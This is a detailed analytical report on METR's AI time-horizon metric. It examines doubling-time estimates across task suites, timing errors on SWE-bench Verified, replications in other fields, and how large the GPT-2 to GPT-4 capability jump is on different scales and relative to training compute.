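The doubling time since 2023 changed more, falling from 165 days on TH1 (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days on TH1.1 (107 to 161). For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the human times, so the growth rate seems to depend more on which tasks METR uses than on how it timed them. METR says it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR adds that the range of work its tasks represent isn't very well defined, so different reasonable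 extensions of the suite could give quite different trends.

A few tasks can greatly change the longest horizons. METR repeated its analysis without the roughly 15% of TH1.1 tasks that are public. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in TH1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's more recent evaluations of public models' ability to speed up AI research.

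### SWE-bench Verified and the timing of easy tasks

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and Django. The benchmark's official repository already held results for each task, so they didn't need to run any models. They used results from six models released between late 2023 and late 2024.

The human times came from contractors, who had sorted the tasks into four categories: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Kwa and colleagues assigned each task the geometric mean of its category's limits, so a task in the shortest category counted as 3.9 minutes and one in the next as 30 minutes.

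| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.56 min | 1.18 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 min | 0.83 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.17 min | 5.96 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.22 min | 5.91 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 28.98 min | 16.88 min |
| o1 | 39.21 min | 51.21 min |

The horizon also grew exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon increased 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified and less than fivefold on METR's tasks.

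Kwa and colleagues suspected that the contractors' estimates for the easiest tasks were too short, so they had their own baseliners do a few of these tasks. Four tasks from the under-15-minute category took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes assumed in the analysis. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour category took between two and three hours each, close to the assumed two hours.

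The benchmark's time estimates assume some familiarity with the code, which METR's baseliners lacked. Someone who needs half an hour to get to know the code will take far longer than estimated on a five-minute fix, but only a little longer on a three-hour one.

The error shortened the horizons of the weaker models, which succeed mainly on easy tasks, but left o1's roughly right, so growth looked too fast. GPT-4's horizon of 1.18 minutes is also an extrapolation, because every task in the benchmark has a longer assigned time. Four retimed tasks are too few to correct the estimate. Replacing 3.9 minutes with 32.9 would give the easiest category a slightly longer time than the next one up.

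On SWE-bench Verified, an error in the short tasks alone changed the ratio between GPT-4's and o1's horizons by a factor of about nine. This matters for GPT-2 and GPT-4 because their horizons also come from tasks at opposite ends of the range of task lengths.

### Other fields

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from fields such as science, mathematics, driving and operating a computer. It again relied on published scores, many of which are a single percentage for a whole benchmark. A single percentage isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope, so METR used two methods:

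- **Scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels.** METR fitted the horizon and slope together, much as in the paper. It left out a benchmark if most models' success depended too weakly on task length.
- **One overall score.** METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, then found the horizon that would produce the model's score, given the lengths of the benchmark's tasks.

On METR's own suite, horizons estimated from overall scores were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two. The slope this method assumes can still distort estimates of growth. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, has a much steeper slope than METR's suite, so the method exaggerated the differences between models on it and made progress look faster.

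METR also added the correction for guessing that Kwa and colleagues had left out.

The human times were rougher than those in the paper. For contest mathematics, one of METR's researchers attempted 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used his own typical times from practising for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. The levels below are therefore less reliable than those for software.

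The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer were far shorter but grew at a similar rate, and METR estimated that they were about two years behind.

Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR calculated this horizon by converting the average distance driven before a person had to take over into time and multiplying by 0.69, which is the half-life formula for a constant failure rate. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

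A horizon has little meaning for some kinds of task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that small drop would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suggests that a question about a long video usually takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether o1 could do it.

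METR doesn't discuss any results for GPT-2 or GPT-3 in these fields. The earliest model in its LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. The study supports exponential growth among recent models in several fields, but it can't confirm the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### Outside replications

*WeirdML Time Horizons* covers models from 2023 to 2026, starting with GPT-4. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as recognising shapes among scattered points. Its creator set five score thresholds for each task, from 25% to 95%, so each task provided both easier and harder goals. He had no money to time people doing the tasks, so he asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each threshold.

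On this scale, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 24 minutes, with an interval of 4 to 51 minutes. But before seeing the models' figures, the creator had estimated the times for three tasks, and his estimates were three to eight times shorter. Dividing GPT-4's 24 minutes by those factors gives 3 to 8 minutes, a range that includes both of METR's values. He thinks this close match with METR's levels is probably a coincidence. The growth rate is more certain, because the adjustment only changes the doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

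The thresholds also showed a problem with using time to measure difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was shorter with only the high thresholds than with only the low ones. If human time fully captured difficulty, both sets should have given the same horizon. The creator suggests that some long tasks mainly require a lot of routine code, which is easy for a model, while others depend on one good idea. Errors in the estimated times could also explain the difference.

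In an independent study of cybersecurity tasks, Peters (2025) measured models going back to GPT-2. The study combines five sets of tasks, whose estimated human times run from half a second to 25 hours. Unlike those of SWAA and HCAST, the time ranges of these sets overlap: one covers 1 to 30 seconds, another 4 seconds to 4 minutes, and a third 10 seconds to 10 minutes. Peters ran the largest version of GPT-2, davinci-002 for GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo for GPT-3.5. The study leaves out GPT-4 because the original models were no longer available to him.

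Peters found that horizons doubled about every five months and reached six minutes by mid-2025. An exponential curve fit the data well (R² = 0.94), but the fit is less secure at the early end because, at that rate, the curve falls to about 0.03 seconds, far below his shortest task, in November 2019, the date he uses for GPT-2. He also assumed scores of zero for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the three harder sets, ran each model only once per task, and estimated most human times with help from an AI model.

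A later study in the same field found much slower long-run growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by the firm Lyptus Research, which used METR's method and involved ten security professionals. The firm found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, close to the earlier study's five months, but 9.8 months since 2019. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, doubling every 9.8 months would lengthen the horizon about 30-fold, compared with about 900-fold for doubling every five months.

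### Messier tasks

Real work is often less tidy than a benchmark. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that tend to make real work harder, and counted how many it had. One feature is that an early mistake can do permanent damage, and another is that there is no easy way to check an answer before submitting it.

The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, relative to what the task's length predicted. The number of features explained about a quarter of the variation in the difference between actual and predicted success rates.

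Messiness lowered the models' success rates but did not visibly slow their improvement. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half of the suite. The researchers chose messiness features that they expected to trouble current models, which may exaggerate the effect on success rates. They also had few short, messy tasks.

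The result for trends doesn't extend to the early GPT models. The stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero on the messier half, and the researchers didn't rate SWAA questions for messiness. But a SWAA question is a single step with one right answer, so it must have very few messy features. HCAST tasks therefore probably have two or three more of these features, as well as taking longer. At 8 percentage points each, the extra features could explain part of the sudden drop in success rates between the two sets.

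### Running the recent trend back to GPT-2

If growth was steady, the trend among recent models should also predict the horizons of older ones. Kwa and colleagues concluded that it does, because the trend they measured for 2023 to 2025 without SWAA tasks, a doubling every 172 days, roughly agrees with the full series.

The same test can start from GPT-4's own horizon. The figures that follow are a rough calculation made here, not METR's. GPT-4 came out 1,489 days after GPT-2. At 172 days per doubling:

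- Number of doublings: 1,489 ÷ 172 ≈ 8.66
- Growth: 2^8.66 ≈ 404
- Predicted horizon for GPT-2: 324 seconds ÷ 404 ≈ 0.8 seconds

The table repeats this with the doubling times from METR's two suites.

| Trend | Doubling time | GPT-4's horizon | Predicted horizon for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 2023–2025, without SWAA | 172 days | 5.4 min | 0.8 s |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 5.4 min | 0.6 s |
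| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 3.5 min | 0.08 s |

The measured value is 2.4 seconds. A prediction of 0.8 seconds is three times too short, which isn't alarming when each model's horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two. The TH1.1 prediction is 30 times too short. It is still only 0.7 seconds with the slowest growth in METR's interval (161 days per doubling) and the longest horizon in GPT-4's interval (6.9 minutes). So the agreement that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 largely disappears with the newer tasks.

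One explanation is that growth sped up after 2023. If so, GPT-2's 2.4 seconds could be correct, and the mistake would be applying a recent growth rate to earlier years. TH1.1 gives some direct support for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes in November, or about one doubling every 113 days. Both values come from long tasks, so neither SWAA nor the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes can explain the fast growth.

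Horizons grew much more slowly just after GPT-4. When METR ran the new suite on its old software, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 GPT-4. That is less than one doubling in 14 months. Both estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the 131-day doubling time averages a slow period and a fast one, which makes it a poor basis for estimating growth before 2023.

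Kwa and colleagues plausibly suggest that developers sped up growth from 2024 by training models to carry out long series of actions, with rewards based on the outcome. They add that this may have been a one-time gain. OpenAI trained GPT-2 long before developers used such methods for language models.

The other explanation is that the seconds measured on SWAA and the minutes measured on HCAST don't form one consistent scale. If SWAA questions are easy for models relative to their length, GPT-2's measured horizon is too long compared with GPT-4's. Lucky guesses and the lack of messy features would both have this effect. The scale also has a lower limit, because every SWAA time includes reading a question and choosing an answer. Nobody can do that in 0.08 seconds, so METR could not have measured a horizon that short, however weak the model was.

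The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes may add to the mismatch. GPT-4's horizon is near the lower end of that range, and by October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached the upper end, at 29 minutes on TH1. If tasks hardly get harder for models across that range, a modest improvement in ability would have produced a large increase in the horizon. The growth rate since 2023 would then overstate how fast ability was improving, and extrapolating it backwards would make GPT-2's horizon too short.

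The time that baseliners spent reading HCAST instructions can't explain the mismatch. Subtracting it would shorten GPT-4's horizon and lower the prediction for GPT-2 even further.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The fast growth in 2025 appears even when only long tasks are counted, so it doesn't depend on how SWAA and HCAST are combined. But it isn't evidence about the years before GPT-4, when almost all successes came from SWAA. The size of each effect is unknown because METR has so few tasks between 15 seconds and 4 minutes.

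New tasks of that length would help, but OpenAI has retired its old models, so few are left to test. Peters warned in 2025 that such withdrawals would prevent outsiders from doing this kind of research, and asked AI companies to give researchers access to archived models. Without that access, the best substitutes are open models from 2020 to 2023.

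## Working out the size of the jump

To get the size of the jump, put both horizons in seconds and divide. *AI Doubling Rate* lists GPT-2 at 2.4 seconds and GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes, or 324 seconds, on TH1:

- Ratio: 324 ÷ 2.4 = 135
- Doublings: log₂ 135 ≈ 7.1
- Orders of magnitude: log₁₀ 135 ≈ 2.1

With GPT-4's revised value of 3.5 minutes (210 seconds), the ratio is 210 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 88, which is 6.5 doublings or 1.9 orders of magnitude. This ratio mixes two task suites, because METR never measured GPT-2 on TH1.1. Kwa and colleagues round GPT-2's horizon to 2 seconds, and using 2 instead of 2.4 would raise the ratio based on GPT-4's earlier value from 135 to 162.

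It is safer to state the result in doublings. If one of the two horizons is wrong by up to a factor of two, the ratio could be anywhere from 68 to 270, but the number of doublings changes by at most one.

### Three unequal steps

The table splits the jump at GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, using METR's release dates.

| Step | Ratio | Doublings | Days between releases | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
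| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 469 | 248 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 656 | 323 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 364 | 115 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, revised | 5.8 | 2.5 | 364 | 144 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 135 | 7.1 | 1,489 | 210 |

Over the whole period the horizon doubled every 210 days on average, almost the same as the 207 days METR found for 2019 to 2025. The pace within the period looks very uneven, because GPT-4 arrived a year after GPT-3.5 and accounts for nearly half of the doublings.

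The unevenness depends heavily on GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds, which METR had to interpolate across a range of task lengths with very few tasks. If the true value were 20 seconds, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 would be 2.2-fold and the step to GPT-4 would be 16-fold. If it were two minutes, the steps would be 13-fold and 2.7-fold, and GPT-3.5 would be the bigger advance. So these data aren't enough to determine which release was the biggest advance. The total increase is more reliable because it doesn't depend on GPT-3.5's horizon or on any difference between the original GPT-3 and its stand-in.

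### How the total changes with each choice

The ratios below were calculated for this report, and METR has not published any of them. In the rows marked "rough", at least one of the horizons was also estimated for this report.

| Choice | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Ratio | Doublings | Task sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.4 s | 5.4 min | 135 | 7.1 | TH1 |
| Revised GPT-4 | 2.4 s | 3.5 min | 88 | 6.5 | Mixed: TH1, TH1.1 |
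| GPT-4's 95% interval, original | 2.4 s | 2.5–10.3 min | 63–258 | 6.0–8.0 | TH1 |
| GPT-4's 95% interval, revised | 2.4 s | 1.6–6.9 min | 40–173 | 5.3–7.4 | Mixed: TH1, TH1.1 |
| GPT-2 between 0.5 and 3 seconds | 0.5–3 s | 5.4 min | 108–648 | 6.8–9.3 | TH1 |
| Independent twofold errors in both (rough) | 1.2–4.8 s | 2.7–10.8 min | 51–360 | 5.7–8.5 | TH1 |
| GPT-2 corrected for guessing (rough) | 0.8–1.3 s | 5.4 min | 250–390 | 8.0–8.6 | TH1 |
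| Instruction time taken off GPT-4 (rough) | 2.4 s | 1.4–4.1 min | 34–101 | 5.1–6.7 | TH1 |
| November 2023 version of GPT-4 | 2.4 s | 8.5 min | 213 | 7.7 | TH1 |
| November version on SWE-bench Verified | 2.4 s | 1.18 min | 30 | 4.9 | Mixed: TH1, SWE-bench Verified |
| 80% horizon (rough) | 0.4–0.6 s | 54–81 s | 90–203 | 6.5–7.7 | TH1 |

METR's note on the limits of time horizons gives a range of 0.5 to 3 seconds for GPT-2, which is not a confidence interval. If both horizons are uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, which puts it between about 50 and 360.

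Correcting for guessing requires a slope. METR's comparison of different fields gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on its original suite, or about 0.87 in natural logarithms. With that slope, a horizon of 2.4 seconds matches GPT-2's SWAA score of 40% if a typical question takes 3.8 seconds. Without lucky guesses, GPT-2 would score between 21% and 28%, which puts its horizon at 0.8 to 1.3 seconds on the same curve. This treats all SWAA questions as equally long, which they aren't, but it shows that correcting for guessing could roughly double or triple the ratio.

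On short HCAST tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time on instructions, and removing that time has the opposite effect. The lower ratio, 34, is too pessimistic, because any job includes some time spent on instructions. The two corrections may largely cancel out. If the task length is one second for GPT-2 and four minutes for GPT-4, the ratio is 240, well within the range that ordinary measurement error allows.

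SWE-bench Verified gives the smallest ratio, but that ratio is doubtful because the benchmark's easiest tasks took METR's baseliners about eight times as long as the analysis assumed. The 1.18-minute estimate is therefore probably far too short. GPT-2 never attempted the benchmark, so its 2.4-second estimate still comes from SWAA.

If the two models' curves had the same slope, the ratio would still be exactly 135 at an 80% success rate. The range in the table comes from assuming that each model's 80% horizon could be anywhere from four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. GPT-2's 80% horizon of about half a second is shorter than any task in the suite, so it is extrapolated from the model's curve rather than observed.

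There is also some disagreement about what an 80% horizon is. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two definitions:

- **Typical:** the model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- **Marginal:** the model succeeds 80% of the time on a task drawn at random from those of that length.

Hard tasks lower the marginal figure more than easy tasks raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, Moss gets 21 minutes under the typical definition and 0.8 minutes under the marginal one, while METR's paper reports about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own statistical model, which uses the marginal definition, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two definitions agree at 50%, which is a good reason to measure the jump there.

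Excluding the SWE-bench Verified row, the plausible results range from roughly 50-fold to a few hundredfold, or about six to eight and a half doublings. For the jump to be as small as tenfold or as large as a thousandfold, several of the errors would have to be large and all in the same direction.

### Are all doublings the same size?

Counting doublings treats the step from two seconds to four seconds as equal to the step from two minutes to four minutes. That is fair if a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. METR assumes this in fitting its curve, although it also calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models.

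In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks in 79 families and 26 AI systems. Their simplest model is:

log(odds of success) = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

- α describes the ability of the AI system.
- β is a slope that all the systems share.
- *t* is the task's human time.
- *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI.

If *f* is a straight line, this is the common-slope curve that METR has also tried. Nguyen and Fithian let *f* bend by using a spline, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces. They required only that it never fall and that it match the straight line at the shortest and longest tasks. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and these predicted no better than simpler curves. A single shared spline can use the results of all 26 systems.

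A fuller version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, which is *f* plus or minus an amount shared by the task's family and another specific to the task. The spread around *f* can be wider at some task lengths than at others. This version also accounts for repeated runs on a task tending to have the same result.

To check the models on unseen data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted to the other four. Two of their four scores measure how close the predicted chances of success are to the actual results, and the other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 50% horizon, a system's score gets worse with every failure on a task shorter than its estimated horizon and every success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, giving 12 comparisons.

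Both versions of the spline model did better than the straight line on all 12. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for a bend comes from the pooled results, not from GPT-4 alone.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Whether a task takes a person 3 minutes or 25 is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it. Nguyen and Fithian also compared a system with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon. The two systems' predicted success rates differ much less than those of other systems equally far apart on METR's chart, for tasks of every length from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

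### Why GPT-4's horizon can move so much

Under this model, a system's horizon *h* is the length at which difficulty matches ability:

*f*(log₂ *h*) = α ÷ β

A small change in ability therefore changes log₂ *h* by that amount divided by the steepness of *f*. Where the curve is nearly flat, its steepness is close to zero, so even a small change in ability produces a large change in log₂ *h*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the curve between 2 and 30 minutes is one fifth as steep as elsewhere. An improvement that would normally lengthen a horizon by 20% would then multiply GPT-4's by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, raising it from 5.4 minutes to 13. An equal loss of ability would lower it to 2.2 minutes. The same changes would move GPT-2's horizon only between 2 and 2.9 seconds, because it is on a steeper part of the curve. With GPT-2 fixed at 2.4 seconds, a difference in GPT-4 that would hardly show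 in ordinary use could put the ratio of their horizons anywhere from about 54 to 340.

METR's own estimates are somewhat steadier than this because the position of the logistic curve depends on GPT-4's results at every task length. But the curve can't follow the flat stretch, so 5.4 or 3.5 minutes may not be the length at which GPT-4 actually succeeds half the time.

METR's horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores more closely than they match the pair's corrected horizons. So METR's figures could be more evenly spaced as measures of ability than as measures of time. Correcting GPT-4's horizon for the flat stretch gives a better estimate in minutes, but equal multiples of those minutes no longer represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the ability scores when this is a concern, though the scores lack a readable unit.

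Nguyen and Fithian don't discuss any model older than GPT-4, but their 26 systems probably include GPT-2 and the stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they describe systems of the GPT-4 era as mid-strength and refer to weaker ones. METR had also measured 23 models from GPT-4 onwards on TH1.1 by May 2026, which leaves exactly three of the 26 to be the older models. But the older models can't help much with the most important part of the curve, between seconds and minutes. METR has few tasks in that range, so the spline's shape there depends mostly on the requirement that it be smooth.

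If the curve is right, most of the jump took place where difficulty rises steadily with task length, so that each doubling is meaningful. Going from 2.4 seconds to 2 minutes, which falls in this range, is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. The remaining 1.4 doublings (0.8 with the revised value for GPT-4) are in the flat stretch, where a doubling may mean little.

Moss looked at the same relationship and saw little curvature. Nguyen and Fithian's test is stronger, because they fitted the bend and checked it on hidden tasks, whereas Moss assumed a straight line and looked for a pattern in the errors it left. One of two other problems Moss found is that the shortest tasks include a cluster that is easier than their length suggests, perhaps because such short times carry almost no information about difficulty. If so, GPT-2's estimated horizon is too long and the true jump is larger.

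The other problem is that the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how hard that task is for AI, even when it ranks large groups of tasks quite well. According to Moss, a sizeable share of tasks are as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. That is a difference of 4.5 doublings, compared with 7.1 between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### The case for measuring in time

The main argument for the time scale, which Kwa and colleagues call intuitive, is that people can understand it. A reader who knows nothing about AI can picture a two-second question and a five-minute errand, but would need a description of SWAA to understand a rise from 40% to 98% on it. Nguyen and Fithian call this kind of method "capability anchoring" and mention an older example from schools, the Lexile Framework, which puts readers and texts on the same difficulty scale.

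Measuring tasks by how long they take people also lets researchers compare different tests. Science questions and software bugs are scored differently, but both take people time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks without a shared unit of this kind. It can cover a wider range of tests, but one point on it doesn't correspond to a known quantity such as an hour of work.

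Task length is a useful unit only if longer tasks are harder for models, so METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison of fields if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. A slope below 0.25 means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's own suite, the average slope is 0.6, which means an 82% rise in those odds. Task length is a strong predictor of failure there, although the relationship is flat in the middle of the range.

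Nguyen and Fithian propose another test for a large gap between two horizons. Calling the gap a large gain would be misleading if the stronger system did little better than the weaker one on tasks at either horizon. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 easily passes this test on the nearest available data. GPT-4 scored 98% on SWAA, against GPT-2's 40%, and 23% on HCAST, where METR assumes GPT-2 would have scored zero.

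### Why 135 times longer is not 135 times more capable

Gregory Lewis makes the most thorough case against reading horizons as amounts of ability, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Degrees Celsius are evenly spaced, so one degree is always the same amount of warming, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because the zero is arbitrary. To say that one model is 135 times as capable as another, we would need a capability scale with both even spacing and a true zero. Minutes have both as a measure of time, but they may not as a measure of ability. Similarly, someone who scores six out of ten in a maths test isn't necessarily 50% better at maths than someone who scores four.

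Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis shows that if ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the gain between these two versions would be greater than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Recent horizons have wide error bars, but Lewis points out that any exponential curve produces similar examples.

The results for the GPT models are equally strange. The table shows each step's share of the total gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on five scales, calculated here from METR's results and rounded.

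| Scale | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in seconds | 2% | 9% | 89% |
| Doublings of the horizon | 27% | 29% | 45% |
| SWAA score | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Doublings of the odds of success on SWAA | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| HCAST score | 0% | 4% | 96% |

Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 accounts for 2% of the total gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 when the gain is measured in seconds of task length, and 43% when it is measured in SWAA scores. The order of the models is almost the only result that is the same on all five scales.

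The size of the jump also depends on the scale used to measure the same runs. If all models have METR's average slope, each doubling of the horizon multiplies a model's odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. After 7.1 doublings, a 135-fold increase in horizon, GPT-4's odds would be about 70 times GPT-2's. The SWAA results roughly agree. GPT-4's odds were 49 to 1 and GPT-2's were 2 to 3, a 73-fold difference, though one more or one fewer correct answer from GPT-4 would change that to anything from about 40 to 300. Average scores differ much less. According to Lewis, SWAA makes up about a quarter of METR's suite, so GPT-2 scored roughly 10% overall and GPT-4 roughly 40%, a fourfold difference.

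Lewis suggests that the multiples are so large because of how the time people need grows with a task's difficulty, not because of AI. If that time grows exponentially, steady progress in ability will look exponential when measured in minutes. Research on test-taking supports this, since completion times tend to be log-normal and more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. METR's maintainers fixed issues 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors, but few people would call them 5 to 18 times as able. On this view, "seven doublings" describes the jump more sensibly than "135-fold", because each doubling is a roughly equal step in ability.

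Even measured in doublings, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may be inflated, because METR's evidence switches from SWAA to HCAST between them. Lewis argues that HCAST separates strong models from weak ones more sharply than SWAA does, because a long job consists of many small actions. If a job takes 100 actions that must all succeed, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time, GPT-3.5's score on SWAA, would finish it 0.6% of the time. At GPT-4's 98%, it would finish 13% of the time. A three-point improvement on single actions therefore makes a model 22 times as likely to finish the job, which is close to the ratio between the two models' HCAST scores of 1% and 23%.

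Lewis's conclusion that current measures can rank models but not show how far apart they are is slightly too strong for METR's tasks. If every task separated strong models from weak ones equally sharply, equal steps in Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores would multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. Their model assumes this by using one slope for all tasks, and it predicts results on hidden tasks well. But Lewis also argues that such a scale measures how well a model does METR's tasks, and equal steps on it might not match equal gains in software engineering ability, let alone general capability.

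The horizon could instead be treated as a measure of useful work, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis finds this more reasonable than treating it as a measure of capability, but still a loose fit. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can automate. A model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

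Paid work is barely a useful comparison for GPT-2 and GPT-4, because both would usually fail even a one-hour task, which is about the shortest that could be a paid project. METR's average slope implies an 11% chance of success on such a task for GPT-4 and about 0.2% for GPT-2.

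## Comparing the jump with compute and with later models

OpenAI used roughly 5,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it used for GPT-2. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts it at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For GPT-3, *GPT-4 Predictions* uses the figure of 3.14 × 10²³ from Epoch AI's dataset. A common estimate for GPT-2 is 4 × 10²¹, but it is rough because OpenAI didn't say how long it trained the model.

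The table lists these figures alongside METR's horizons. The last column shows how many times longer the horizon became for each tenfold increase in compute. Over the whole jump, the horizon grew 135-fold while compute grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by about 135^(1/3.7) ≈ 3.8.

| Step | Growth in compute | Growth in horizon | Horizon per tenfold compute |
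|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 79-fold | 3.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 64-fold | 36-fold | 7.3-fold |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 5,000-fold | 135-fold | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4, revised | 5,000-fold | 88-fold | 3.4-fold |

If OpenAI trained GPT-2 with half as much compute, the increase in compute is four orders of magnitude, and the rate for the 135-fold jump is also 3.4. Measurement error in the horizons matters more, since a 50-fold jump would give a rate of 2.9 and a 360-fold jump would give 4.9.

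The increases in time horizon from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 look very different, although compute grew by a similar factor in each step. Part of the difference may arise because METR measured davinci-002 as a stand-in for GPT-3, while the compute estimate is for the original 2020 model. Only GPT-2 and GPT-4 have a measured horizon and a compute estimate for the same model, and two points aren't enough to show whether a steady relationship exists.

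### What else improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4

Developers also learned to use compute more efficiently. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. He cited Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who had just trained a model equivalent to GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original cost around $100,000 in 2019. Some of that saving presumably comes from better chips.

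Researchers combine the two kinds of progress into "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency grew by a factor of 3 to 3.5 a year, it would have risen 88-fold to 165-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Effective compute would then have grown by 5.6 to 5.9 orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase would correspond to a horizon only 2.3 or 2.4 times as long.

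The efficiency estimates mostly concern how well a model predicts text, and they leave out some of what helps it finish a task, such as training it to follow instructions or use tools. For example, a little extra training might have fixed the formatting errors of GPT-3's stand-in. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, scale accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade. All these factors rose together from 2019 to 2023, so we can't tell from the GPT models alone how much each contributed.

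A cleaner test compares models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They plotted log horizon against log training compute and fitted a line for each combination of family and benchmark, using the same slope for all of them. After they allowed each combination its own starting level, the shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

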